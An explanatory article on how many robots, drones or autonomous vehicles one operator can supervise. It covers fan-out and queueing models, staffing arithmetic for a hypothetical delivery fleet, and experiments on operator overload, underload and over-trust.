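# How many robots one person can supervise, and when the person can be removed

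## What a supervision ratio counts

A supervision ratio is the number of robots, vehicles or drones that one operator looks after at a given moment. A technician steering one bomb-disposal robot works at a ratio of 1, while someone who responds to queries from forty delivery robots works at a ratio of 40. The operator is whoever watches, advises or controls the machines, whatever their job title.

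The ratio can also fall below 1. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, wrote that the air, ground and water robots of their day each needed several people, and that researchers wanted one person to supervise several robots instead, partly to save money and partly to let one person do more. According to *Live Document*, a survey of research on how people work with robots, an unmanned aircraft typically had a pilot and a second person for the cameras and sensors, and one search-and-rescue researcher held that a robot in that work needs at least two people. The survey also reports a suggestion to ask instead how many people a fixed number of robots needs, if people can hand robots to one another. That question fits a control room better, because operators there share a pool of machines.

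### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it as work in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, watch it, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer runs a control loop through its own sensors and motors. A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing with a target and correcting, as in a thermostat. The report's simplest example is a lift attendant. The doors close automatically, but the attendant presses the "door open" button on seeing a passenger about to step in.

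One account divides the supervisor's work into five steps. The person plans, instructs the computer, monitors how it carries out the instructions, intervenes where the automatic control falls short, and learns from the result in order to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat at very short intervals, while learning and replanning repeat at long ones. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists six steps because it separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. The extra step matters for ratios because an operator who turns to a stuck robot has to work out what is wrong before fixing it, and the diagnosis can take longer than the fix.

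Under this scheme, one person can supervise several machines. Sheridan and Hennessy described one supervisor's computer "fanning out" to many low-level controllers, and researchers now use "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep working effectively. Crandall and Cummings draw two loops for each robot. The lower loop, between the robot and its surroundings, runs all the time. The upper loop, between the robot and the person, closes only when the person attends to that robot. Crandall and Cummings assume that people attend to one robot at a time, so with eight robots, at least seven are running on the lower loop alone at any moment.

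### From steering one robot to having no operator

The most demanding arrangement is remote driving, in which a distant operator steers, brakes or otherwise moves the machine directly. One person can drive only one machine at a time this way.

In continuous monitoring, the machine moves on its own, but the operator watches all the time and must notice trouble without being alerted. One person can watch several machines, though each added machine leaves less attention for the others.

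In remote assistance, the machine controls its own motion, and the operator responds to its requests for help or suggests a course. This can be hard to distinguish from remote driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on what the vehicle does with the operator's input. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and then acts on the steering and brakes. The operator is assisting if the input feeds only the sensing or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or motors. The test does not depend on what equipment the operator uses. For example, if a vehicle stops for a shadow that its software has classed as an obstacle, an operator could turn a steering wheel to show that the path ahead is clear. This would still be assistance if the software used the movement only as confirmation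 that the path was clear.

With help on request, the operator acts only when a machine asks. Shi and colleagues call remote assistance reactive when the vehicle asks for help and proactive when the operator spots the need while monitoring. As they describe it, Germany's Road Traffic Act provides for a reactive "technical supervisor". A vehicle that reaches its limits must stop in a way that keeps risk low, notify the supervisor and supply the necessary information. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed or suggest another, but the vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger someone. The law does not generally require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously.

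Under full automation no operator has any part in the work, so the ratio has nothing to divide by.

A single operator can move between these roles within a minute. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant who tells a vehicle that an area that looks blocked is drivable. The vehicle may then enter conditions its software was not designed for, and may ignore an object it had correctly detected. They hold that the assistant must watch continuously until the vehicle is back within its limits, which means that a person with thirty vehicles is supervising only one during that time.

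Official definitions also differ on where remote driving ends and remote assistance begins. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts watching the road in readiness for an immediate, safety-critical intervention as remote driving, along with steering and braking, and excludes such interventions from remote assistance. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes rules, adopted that month, under which a remote assistant may alert a vehicle's software that it needs to fall back to a low-risk stop. Someone who watches ten cars with a stop button at hand could therefore be a remote driver under BSI's definition and a remote assistant under California's. The ratio is 10 either way, but whether a table of "vehicles per remote assistant" includes that person could depend on the definition it uses.

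Military writers usually describe the human role with a different set of terms, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the US Department of Defense, gives their common meanings. A human in the loop takes a direct part. In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically, which in practice means being able to watch and veto. A human out of the loop (DiNapoli also uses "off the loop") has no part in the decision.

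The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are ambiguous because a machine runs many loops at once. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, complains that many people who use the phrase "in the loop" never define which loop they mean. If a drone holds its own altitude, follows a route that an operator can change, and fires only when the operator approves, the operator is out of the altitude loop, on the route loop and in the firing loop. A claim that one operator can handle twenty such drones with "a human in the loop" could mean twenty approvals in an hour or twenty in the same ten seconds.

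### Safe stop

An operator can leave a machine waiting if it can reach a safe stop by itself, meaning a state in which waiting for help carries little risk. Road regulators call this a minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' draft rules, *Express Terms* (2026), define it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. AVSC (2023), best-practice guidance from an industry consortium, makes the vehicle responsible for reaching this condition. The remote person then offers guidance without directly controlling the vehicle.

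But stopping is not always safe. California now requires companies to report every "vehicle immobilization", which the California State Assembly paper explains as a stop in an active traffic lane after which the vehicle cannot continue and someone has to retrieve or drive it. The company must report the road's speed limit, how many minutes the vehicle stood there, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. A warehouse robot that halts in an aisle reduces throughput somewhat. A car on rail tracks is in danger immediately, and a small drone in the air has to land somewhere or hover until its battery runs down. Queues of waiting machines are therefore tolerable in the warehouse but may not be in the other two cases.

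### One fleet, several ratios

Even after the roles are defined, one fleet has several ratios. A hypothetical company owns 400 delivery robots and has eight operators on duty at all hours. On a weekday afternoon, 300 robots are working and the rest are charging or awaiting repair. At three in the morning, only 60 are working.

Staffing eight posts for 168 hours a week takes 1,344 hours of work. If each person works 40 hours a week, that requires 33.6 people, or about 34 full-time employees, before allowing for leave. Suppose the company also employs 60 field crew, engineers and cleaners.

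| What is counted | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Owned robots per operator on duty | 400 ÷ 8 | 50 |
| Working robots per operator on duty, afternoon | 300 ÷ 8 | 37.5 |
| Working robots per operator on duty, 3 a.m. | 60 ÷ 8 | 7.5 |
| Owned robots per employed operator | 400 ÷ 34 | about 12 |
| Owned robots per employee, field crew, engineers and cleaners included | 400 ÷ 94 | about 4 |

Every line is correct. The company's investors will probably hear 50. The relevant figure for an operator's workload is 37.5, since a robot on a charger seldom needs advice. For labour cost it is 12 or 4, and the 12 drops to 10 if holidays, sickness and training take 15% of paid hours, because the eight posts then need about 40 people. A robotaxi company that announces a number of vehicles per remote assistant could mean any of the first four lines. The number is of little use unless readers know which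 line it refers to, who supplied it and what date it applies to.

### Why a high ratio proves little by itself

A supervision ratio is a staffing decision, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the machines are more autonomous. The invented company could double its ratio by sending four operators home, without making its robots any more capable. Similarly, a low ratio may only mean that a cautious company keeps more operators than its machines need.

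A ratio of 50 robots per operator is modest if the operator only answers an occasional yes-or-no question, but an operator who must notice trouble unprompted on 50 screens is probably not supervising much.

The time allowed for an answer matters as much as the task. From July 2026, California requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls about a vehicle within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation, according to the California State Assembly paper. A company can't meet that deadline if all its staff are busy, even if its vehicles rarely need help. An operator who is allowed ten minutes to answer can serve a longer queue.

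The state of the robot while it waits also matters. Crandall and Cummings divide the time a robot spends underperforming by cause: the operator is already dealing with it, has not noticed its trouble, or has noticed but is busy with something else. More staff would shorten the last of these. Failure to notice is more worrying, because everything looks fine to the operator.

A machine can also fail to detect that it needs help. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* quotes the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman. Where the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safety, he considers frequent calls for assistance a possible problem for economies of scale, not for safety. He sees more danger in a vehicle that should call but doesn't, and is "driving confused without realizing it". Fewer calls allow a higher supervision ratio, so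 a fleet whose vehicles fail to call when they should could have a higher ratio than one whose vehicles do call.

Koopman's reasoning holds only if safety rests with the vehicle. Under guidance from the French transport ministry (DGITM, 2024), a system that instead relies on remote intervention to operate safely must include that intervention in its safety demonstration. For such a system, the number of operators on duty is a safety matter.

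Averages also hide correlated demand, which is when many machines need help at the same time for the same reason. If a flooded street stops 60 of the invented company's robots at once, eight get an operator and 52 wait. California's immobilization reports must state whether several vehicles from the same manufacturer were stuck at the same time.

### Kinds of evidence

How far the ratio can safely rise is partly an empirical question, and there are different kinds of evidence on it. Mathematical models calculate a maximum ratio from quantities such as how long a robot can run unattended and how long an operator takes to help it. They are useful for finding which quantity matters most. *Live Document* treats fan-out as an upper bound and only a guideline for designers.

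Controlled experiments can show cause and effect because the researcher sets the ratio, forces a failure and measures what people do. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that small laboratory tasks may miss critical conditions and that their results are hard to generalise to full-scale operations. Large simulations are closer to the real job, but they are expensive and require training. Sheridan and Hennessy also considered experienced participants essential, and these are harder to recruit than students.

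Field exercises use real machines outdoors with real radio links, but usually for a short time and with a crew that knows it is being watched. Operating records cover far more hours and show what ratio an employer uses in practice, but nobody varied the ratio on purpose, and the employer often chooses what to count. Accident investigations reconstruct one failure minute by minute. For example, they can establish that an operator was looking elsewhere, but not how often operators look elsewhere without an accident.

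Arguments of principle are about whether a person, rather than a machine, ought to make certain decisions, especially the decision to kill. Measurements can't settle that question, but they can show whether an operator supervising twenty machines had time to decide anything.

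## Mathematical models of an operator's capacity

The best-known model of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, compares how long a robot can work alone with how long the person needs to help it. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) expressed this comparison as a short formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and researchers still use versions of it. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality control table for drone fleets, cites one version as the way to estimate how many drones one person can control.

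### Deriving fan-out

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back. A robot alternates between the two, so it takes up this share of the operator's time:

IT / (IT + NT)

Olsen and Goodrich call this share "robot attention demand". A robot that needs one minute of help and then works alone for nine takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so ten such robots take up all of it. Fan-out (FO) is the share turned upside down:

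FO = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

With NT at 9 minutes and IT at 1 minute, fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10 robots. The "+ 1" is the robot getting help while the other nine work. A machine that needs constant steering, as in remote driving, has an NT close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

According to the formula, lengthening NT or shortening IT raises fan-out, but a change that lengthens NT can also lengthen IT. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator can supervise fewer robots. They also point out that slowing a robot down increases its NT, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Fan-out then rises even though each robot gets less done.

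IT also depends on the number of robots. The operator has to choose which robot to help, work out what has happened to it, plan a solution and turn the plan into commands. Choosing takes longer with more robots on the screen, and so does catching up on a robot last seen ten minutes ago. Olsen and Goodrich thought the time spent catching up was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. If helping one robot among ten takes 90 seconds instead of 60, the fan-out in the example drops from 10 to 7. An IT measured on a single robot will therefore tend to overestimate fan-out.

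The derivation also assumes that robots need help strictly in turn, with each one stopping just as the operator finishes helping the one before, and that they don't depend on each other. Crandall and Cummings make the second assumption explicitly, limiting their model to robots with independent tasks, which excludes cases such as two robots carrying one beam.

### Activity time

A year later, Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which runs from the operator's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

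FO = AT / IT

The two versions differ in how much the robot works while the operator is dealing with it. If O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is working, then AT = O × IT + NT. A car moves almost all the time its driver is steering, so O is about 1, which gives the 2003 formula. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0 and fan-out is NT/IT. The difference is small in the running example, where fan-out is 10 robots if O is 1 and 9 if O is 0.

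Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time because neglect time was hard to measure. They had put a simulated robot in a random place, given it a random goal and timed how long it kept going. These times were consistently longer than those seen when people controlled the robots. Videotapes revealed two reasons. People redirected robots that were heading for a dead end before they got stuck, and they often set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. Activity time includes the effect of both habits.

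To test the formula, Olsen and Wood held races in which eight people used up to 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. The simplest of the three types of robot stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and kept trying, and the most advanced planned a route around obstacles within its sensor range. All three had the same controls, so if the formula was right, the IT calculated from it should also be about the same. The calculated IT stayed close to 3 for all three types, even though average fan-out rose from 1.5 for the simplest robots to 5.1 for the most advanced and activity time more than tripled.

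This supports the formula fairly well, but only indirectly, since nobody measured IT itself. A further race showed where the formula fails. As Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots faster, people kept fewer of them active, and the calculated IT fell by more than a quarter. They attributed the drop to people having fewer robots to monitor and switch between. The simulated robots also never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would real ones.

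### Adding the time robots spend waiting

Both formulas leave out the time a robot spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula for unmanned aircraft:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed the problem. With two minutes of waiting, the operator in the running example can supervise 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4 robots instead of 10, even though the robots work alone for as long as before and the operator fixes them just as quickly.

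Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times from an experiment with twelve people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on attack missions in two half-hour sessions, using one of four versions of a planning aid. Including these waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused more waiting than queueing did, accounting for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

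The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a version that warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. They kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. The percentages are rough because only three people tested each version, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. They also present the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many drones someone could control.

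The formula handles queues poorly because it counts a robot's waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That is reasonable when the operator is overlooking a robot in trouble, since the operator is losing time that should have gone into helping it. But a robot in a queue waits because the operator is helping a different robot, and the formula already counts that help as interaction time. In the example with four robots, each robot's full cycle takes twelve minutes, and the operator works for only four of those minutes. The answer of 4 is therefore a cautious planning figure for cases where waiting is harmful, and the operator may well have time for more robots.

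### How long people think a robot can be left

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time mixes up how long the robot can work by itself with how long the operator thinks it can. Goodrich, a co-author, helped devise the 2003 formula. In their model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and the fan-out that people achieve falls further below that bound as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

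An error in either direction reduces the number of robots working. Suppose each robot can work for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. A nervous operator who returns to each robot after four minutes spends one minute in every five on it, and so has time for 5 robots instead of 10. If an overconfident operator with ten robots returns to each after fourteen minutes, each will have been idle for five, and on average fewer than seven of the ten will be active. Yet using the observed fourteen minutes as "neglect time" in the 2003 formula would give a fan-out of 15.

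In a study with human participants, Perkins and colleagues' model predicted fan-out more accurately than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it. A game that the group built for this kind of research, described in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025), shows how to measure the two quantities separately. Players direct robots that collect keys to open locks. Each time they send a robot off, they estimate how long it will work alone, and they can't watch it continuously afterwards. The simulation sets the robot's speed and the distance, so the task's true duration is known, and it records how many robots are active each second.

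*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the new model was again more accurate in a different, more uncertain test setting. The model also looks useful for design. If operators keep returning too early, a more capable robot may not raise the ratio, but a countdown showing when each robot will finish might.

All the formulas so far assume one command per robot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on military swarms, notes that sending a single command to several robots spreads the interaction time among them. If one minute of work sets ten robots going for nine minutes, each robot takes only six seconds of the operator's time, and the 2003 formula gives a fan-out of 91. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended the new model to group commands.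 As the groups grew, operators could see less of what individual robots were doing and were less able to direct them, so an operator in charge of 91 robots in this way may know little about any one of them.

### Why one person might manage more than fan-out predicts

In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Mau (2007) showed mathematically and in simulations that the largest team one person can manage is always at least as big as fan-out, and can be bigger when neglect and interaction times vary. Most critics, by contrast, say that fan-out overestimates how many robots a person can manage.

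The reason is that variation leaves the operator idle at times. Suppose the ten robots' working spells and repairs vary randomly around nine minutes and one minute, with exponentially distributed times, as is usually assumed. The operator is then idle 17% of the time, when all ten robots are working. At other times several robots need help at once, and the average wait for help is two minutes. On average, about 7.5 robots are working, compared with 9 under perfect timing.

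An eleventh robot would fill some of the operator's idle time and raise the number of robots working to about 7.9. With fifteen robots, 8.8 would be working, but each would wait more than five minutes for help. So a team larger than the fan-out of 10 can get more work done, if the longer waits are acceptable.

This makes Mau's conflict with Cummings and Mitchell smaller than it looks. Mau is interested in how much work the whole team completes, while Cummings and Mitchell worry about what happens to a waiting aircraft. Mau's approach seems better for machines that can stop safely and wait, but reckless for machines that can't.

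The order in which the operator helps robots also matters. If one stopped robot needs ten seconds of help and another needs five minutes, their total downtime is 320 seconds when the operator helps the quick one first and 610 seconds in the other order. In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan proposed a method that reduced robots' total downtime in simulations compared with existing methods. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, however, and a simulated operator doesn't get tired or overlook anything.

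### Several operators sharing one queue

Most large fleets have a team of operators. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* describes two ways to organise the team. Each operator can have a fixed set of robots, or any operator can take the next request, as in a call centre. Mathematical models of telephone call centres suit the second arrangement well.

The invented delivery company from the previous section has 300 robots working on a weekday afternoon. Suppose each asks for help once an hour and each request takes one minute to answer. That is 300 requests an hour, or five a minute, so on average five operators are busy. The fan-out formula gives nearly the same result. With NT at 60 minutes and IT at 1 minute, one operator can handle 61 robots, so 300 robots need just under five operators.

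Five operators would not be enough in practice, because requests come in bunches. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang, estimates how long callers wait. If a is the average number of operators' worth of work (here 5) and c is the number of operators on duty, the chance that a request has to wait is:

P = B / (S + B)

where B = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a), and S is the sum of a^k / k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. The mean wait is then P × IT / (c − a).

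For six operators, S is 91.4 and B is 130.2, so P is 130.2/221.6, or 0.59. Since c − a is 1, the mean wait is 0.59 minutes, about 35 seconds. For eight operators, P is 0.17 and c − a is 3, so the mean wait is about 3 seconds.

| Operators on duty | Working robots per operator | Share of time operators are busy | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 100% | all, eventually | grows without limit |
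| 6 | 50 | 83% | 59% | 35 seconds |
| 7 | about 43 | 71% | 32% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 37.5 | 63% | 17% | 3 seconds |

Going from eight operators (37.5 robots each) to six (50 each) makes the average wait more than ten times longer. The share of requests that wait longer than 30 seconds rises from about 4% to about 36%. The busier operators may also perform worse, since Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance got significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

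Eight operators do so well largely because they share a queue. If each had a fixed eighth of the fleet, the same formula would give a mean wait of about 100 seconds, because one operator could have three robots waiting while a colleague had none. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, also found signs in an experiment that operators who coordinate may have spare capacity that a one-person model misses. But sharing could make each answer take longer, because the operator who picks up a request may know nothing about that robot or its street.

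### Correlated demand

Correlated demand can overwhelm even eight operators. If heavy rain triples the request rate, each working robot requests help every 20 minutes instead of every hour. The robots send 15 requests a minute at first, but eight operators can answer only 8 a minute.

The queue doesn't grow by 7 a minute forever, because a robot that is waiting makes no new requests. Let N be the number of robots waiting or being served. The other 300 − N are working and send (300 − N)/20 requests a minute, while the operators clear 8. So each minute N changes by:

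(300 − N)/20 − 8

Starting from the usual 5 robots with an operator, N after t minutes is approximately 140 − 135 × e^(−t/20), or about 58 robots after ten minutes. N levels off near 140, when requests arrive at (300 − 140)/20 = 8 per minute and the operators can just keep up. By then nearly half the fleet has stopped, and a robot waits about 16 minutes for an operator. If the rain stops after ten minutes and the request rate returns to normal, the backlog takes roughly another 14 minutes to clear.

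In the Erlang C calculation, eight operators could comfortably handle the requests before the rain because the calculation assumes that each robot asks for help independently of the others. Three hundred independent robots send an average of 5 requests a minute, usually between 3 and 7, and would practically never send 60 in one minute.

But the flooded street in the previous section's example stopped 60 robots at once. The company would then receive 360 requests in the hour instead of 300, and the Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of only 11 seconds for that average rate, but the last of the 60 robots would wait about seven minutes. Both figures use the same number of requests, but the formula assumes that they arrive independently.

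Assuming that requests are independent also makes a bigger fleet seem easier to staff. Fluctuations in independent requests cancel out more as the fleet grows, so the company needs proportionally fewer spare operators. They don't cancel out when requests share a cause, such as a power cut that darkens traffic lights across a city, as in San Francisco in December 2025. The more vehicles a company has there, the more are affected. A supervision ratio projected from a small pilot fleet to a large one under this assumption is likely to work on most days and fail badly on a few.

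Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, saw the same weakness in call centres, where a local problem can overwhelm the local centre. Better-equipped centres pass calls to a backup in another time zone. A robot company could do the same if the backup staff were free and knew enough about the area. Nickerson and Skiena also calculated that if four cars need a lone operator's help in succession, the last goes unmonitored for over eight minutes. They used an average intervention time of 161 seconds, which other researchers had measured in remote driving.

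Some shared causes are predictable. Nickerson and Skiena considered vehicles that need remote driving only in known places, such as traffic circles, and staggered their departures so that no two were in such a place at once. When 30% of the route needed an operator, the fan-out formula predicted 3.3 vehicles per operator. In their simulations, the effective number was 2.8 when the vehicles took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one. The formula gave a reasonable first estimate, but it was too high in every case they tried, and further off when the vehicles needed help in the same places.

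### Deciding which robot gets help

When there are more stopped robots than operators, someone or something has to choose which robots get help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) was an early attempt to automate that choice and to make each intervention reduce the need for later ones. "DAgger" is short for "dataset aggregation", a training method in which a person shows a robot what to do in the situations it actually gets into.

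The software gives every robot a priority score, based on signs such as a broken safety limit or uncertainty about the next action, and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. While a person controls a robot, the system records what the robot sensed and what the person did. It then adds these examples to the training data and retrains the control software that the whole fleet shares. If the training works, all the robots should cope better next time, so neglect time rises as the fleet gains experience, whereas the fan-out formulas treat it as fixed.

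The scores can mislead, though. Almost two decades earlier, Olsen and Goodrich had given the example of a robot with a bad wheel. If the software prioritizes robots that are making little progress, it will keep sending the operator back to that robot, even though abandoning it may be best.

A later objection to Fleet-DAgger is that it ignores network delays and the time people need to switch between robots. If these add 30 seconds to each one-minute answer in the invented company, the work would occupy 7.5 operators instead of 5. Eight operators would then have almost no spare time, and the mean wait would rise from 3 seconds to about a minute, even though robots make no new requests while they wait.

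### What the models cannot show

The models depend on quantities that differ between jobs and can't be calculated from the models themselves. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, more unexpected changes to the mission made the waits significantly longer.

Queueing models also reveal little about continuous monitoring, because a queue contains only the robots that have asked for help or whose trouble someone has noticed. Suppose the hypothetical company's robots sent only half the requests they should. The workload would fall to 2.5 operators' worth, and the Erlang C formula would predict almost no waiting with eight operators, but 150 robots an hour would carry on with problems nobody knew about.

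The formulas also don't account for whether the operator's answer was right. With robots that run for nine minutes, an operator who glances at the screen and presses "approve" has an interaction time of 20 seconds and a fan-out of 28, compared with 10 for a colleague who takes a full minute to look properly.

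## Controlled experiments on people supervising many machines

In an experiment, researchers can plant a fault and see whether the operator catches it. This lets them distinguish careful approvals from careless ones, which they can't do with the fan-out formulas.

Supervision can fail because machines need attention faster than the operator can give it (overload), or because the operator has so little to do that they stop noticing things (underload). Removing machines relieves overload but can cause underload.

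### Twelve missiles, fifteen drones or three

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran an early capacity study with simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles. Operators watched missiles in flight and redirected them as the battle changed. In a review, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) report that one person could control up to twelve. The missiles flew and navigated themselves, so the operator only had to decide where they should go. For drones attacking air defences, where events move faster, the reviewers give an estimate of five. They also warn that such figures are hard to compare, because researchers mean different things by "control" and automate different parts of the job.

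Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, gave experienced military drone operators several jobs. In one, five operators only had to check that simulated drones were working properly. At first they compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist, one drone at a time, which took five minutes per drone. With five drones to watch, the operators couldn't imagine adding a sixth. When the screen showed all the drones together and marked abnormal readings, the time fell to two minutes. With a single status icon for each drone on a map, operators managed 15 to 17 drones.

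Porat and colleagues then added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. The graphs helped operators find the causes of faults, but the number of drones they could supervise dropped to 10 because they spent more time on diagnosis. The lower number may be more useful, since an operator who sees a fault but has no time to find its cause can't do much about it.

The numbers were much lower when operators also had to use the drones' cameras. Ten operators each had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. In a later experiment with better tools and a simpler task, operators could handle three drones but not four, and some ignored the fourth video feed. So the limit for experienced military operators was about 15 drones in one job and 3 in another.

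*How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 non-military experiments in which one person supervised up to 20 robots. Few of the researchers looked for the point at which extra robots stop helping. Two related studies found that point at nine robots, while Crandall and Cummings saw performance level off at six.

### Overload

*FleetScape* shows what operators lose track of as a fleet grows. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in seven-minute sessions. The drones flew themselves but sometimes lost their GPS signal or came close to a collision. A pilot could take over one drone at a time. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

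| Drones per operator | Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | Reported workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

*FleetScape* concludes that the limit is around 10 drones. But most of the loss of awareness happened between 5 and 10, so a cautious employer might prefer a lower number. One licensed pilot said he would be comfortable with 5, would be pushing it with 10 and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

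The total work done suggests a higher limit. Multiplying the last column by the number of drones gives about 198 inspected points for 5 drones, 382 for 10 and 482 for 15. The buildings had only 532 points, so the largest fleet had nearly run out of points to inspect, which might explain part of its lower output per drone. The best ratio therefore depends on whether inspecting walls quickly matters more than having an operator who knows which drone is in trouble.

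The pilots also worked differently with more drones. With five, they changed routes to finish buildings sooner. With 15, they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts, so they were largely helping on request rather than monitoring continuously. This is safe only if the alerts catch every serious problem.

The fleet stayed the same size throughout each *FleetScape* session, but real fleets change size as machines break down, recharge or arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied such changes with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen participants saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by no more than two from one clip to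 the next. The other 18 saw between 8 and 24, and the number changed by up to 16.

After a small decrease, people generally rated their workload the same or higher than when the number had stayed the same. After a small increase, they rated it the same or lower. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved slightly after decreases.

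Hunt and colleagues think that some of the earlier strain persists after a small decrease, while a large change resets people's attention. A simpler explanation for the ratings is that people stay close to their last answer. Someone who has just answered 5 may be reluctant to drop to 3. Hunt and colleagues had also predicted that larger jumps would shift workload more. They count this prediction as supported, even though the workload differences shrank.

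The drop in accuracy is more relevant to staffing. It suggests that an operator taking over a colleague's machines should get them a few at a time, although remembering the colour of a vanished drone is very different from supervising one. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this kind of monitoring.

### Underload

People get worse at spotting rare signals during a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by having volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

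Recent experiments with several robots are usually too short to show such a decline. The closest evidence comes from *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), in which 18 people sat beside a small arena and tried to keep between 1 and 15 moving robots inside it for up to five minutes. The task felt harder and more exciting with more robots. With one robot, time seemed to pass more slowly than with any larger number, and people felt less absorbed than with most larger numbers. These questionnaire answers suggest boredom but don't show that anyone missed a problem.

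Reliable machines create another problem, over-trust, which is the habit of accepting a machine's answers without checking them because they are usually right. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which armed drones proposed attack plans and operators accepted or rejected them. The plans were usually correct, and operators got used to accepting them. At higher levels of automation, more of the attacks they approved hit things that weren't targets.

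Experiments have given mixed results on whether a machine should wait for the operator's approval or act unless the operator vetoes it. In experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, people supervising up to four drones performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve each action. In other experiments, requiring approval for every action could work very badly under a heavy workload, and letting the machine act unless vetoed could improve performance. Both results make sense if approvals keep a lightly loaded operator involved but overload a busy one.

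*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi Automated Human Machine System Performance* (2014) argues that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a bad design choice. The problem is worse when others still hold the monitor responsible for the outcome.

Operators also need time to regain awareness after their attention has been elsewhere, and several minutes is too long if a drone's engine is failing. In Porat and colleagues' health-monitoring experiment, operators with the improved display noticed most faults early, after about five seconds on average. They took an average of 13 minutes to find the cause until they had the graphs, which cut this to under five minutes in 95% of cases.

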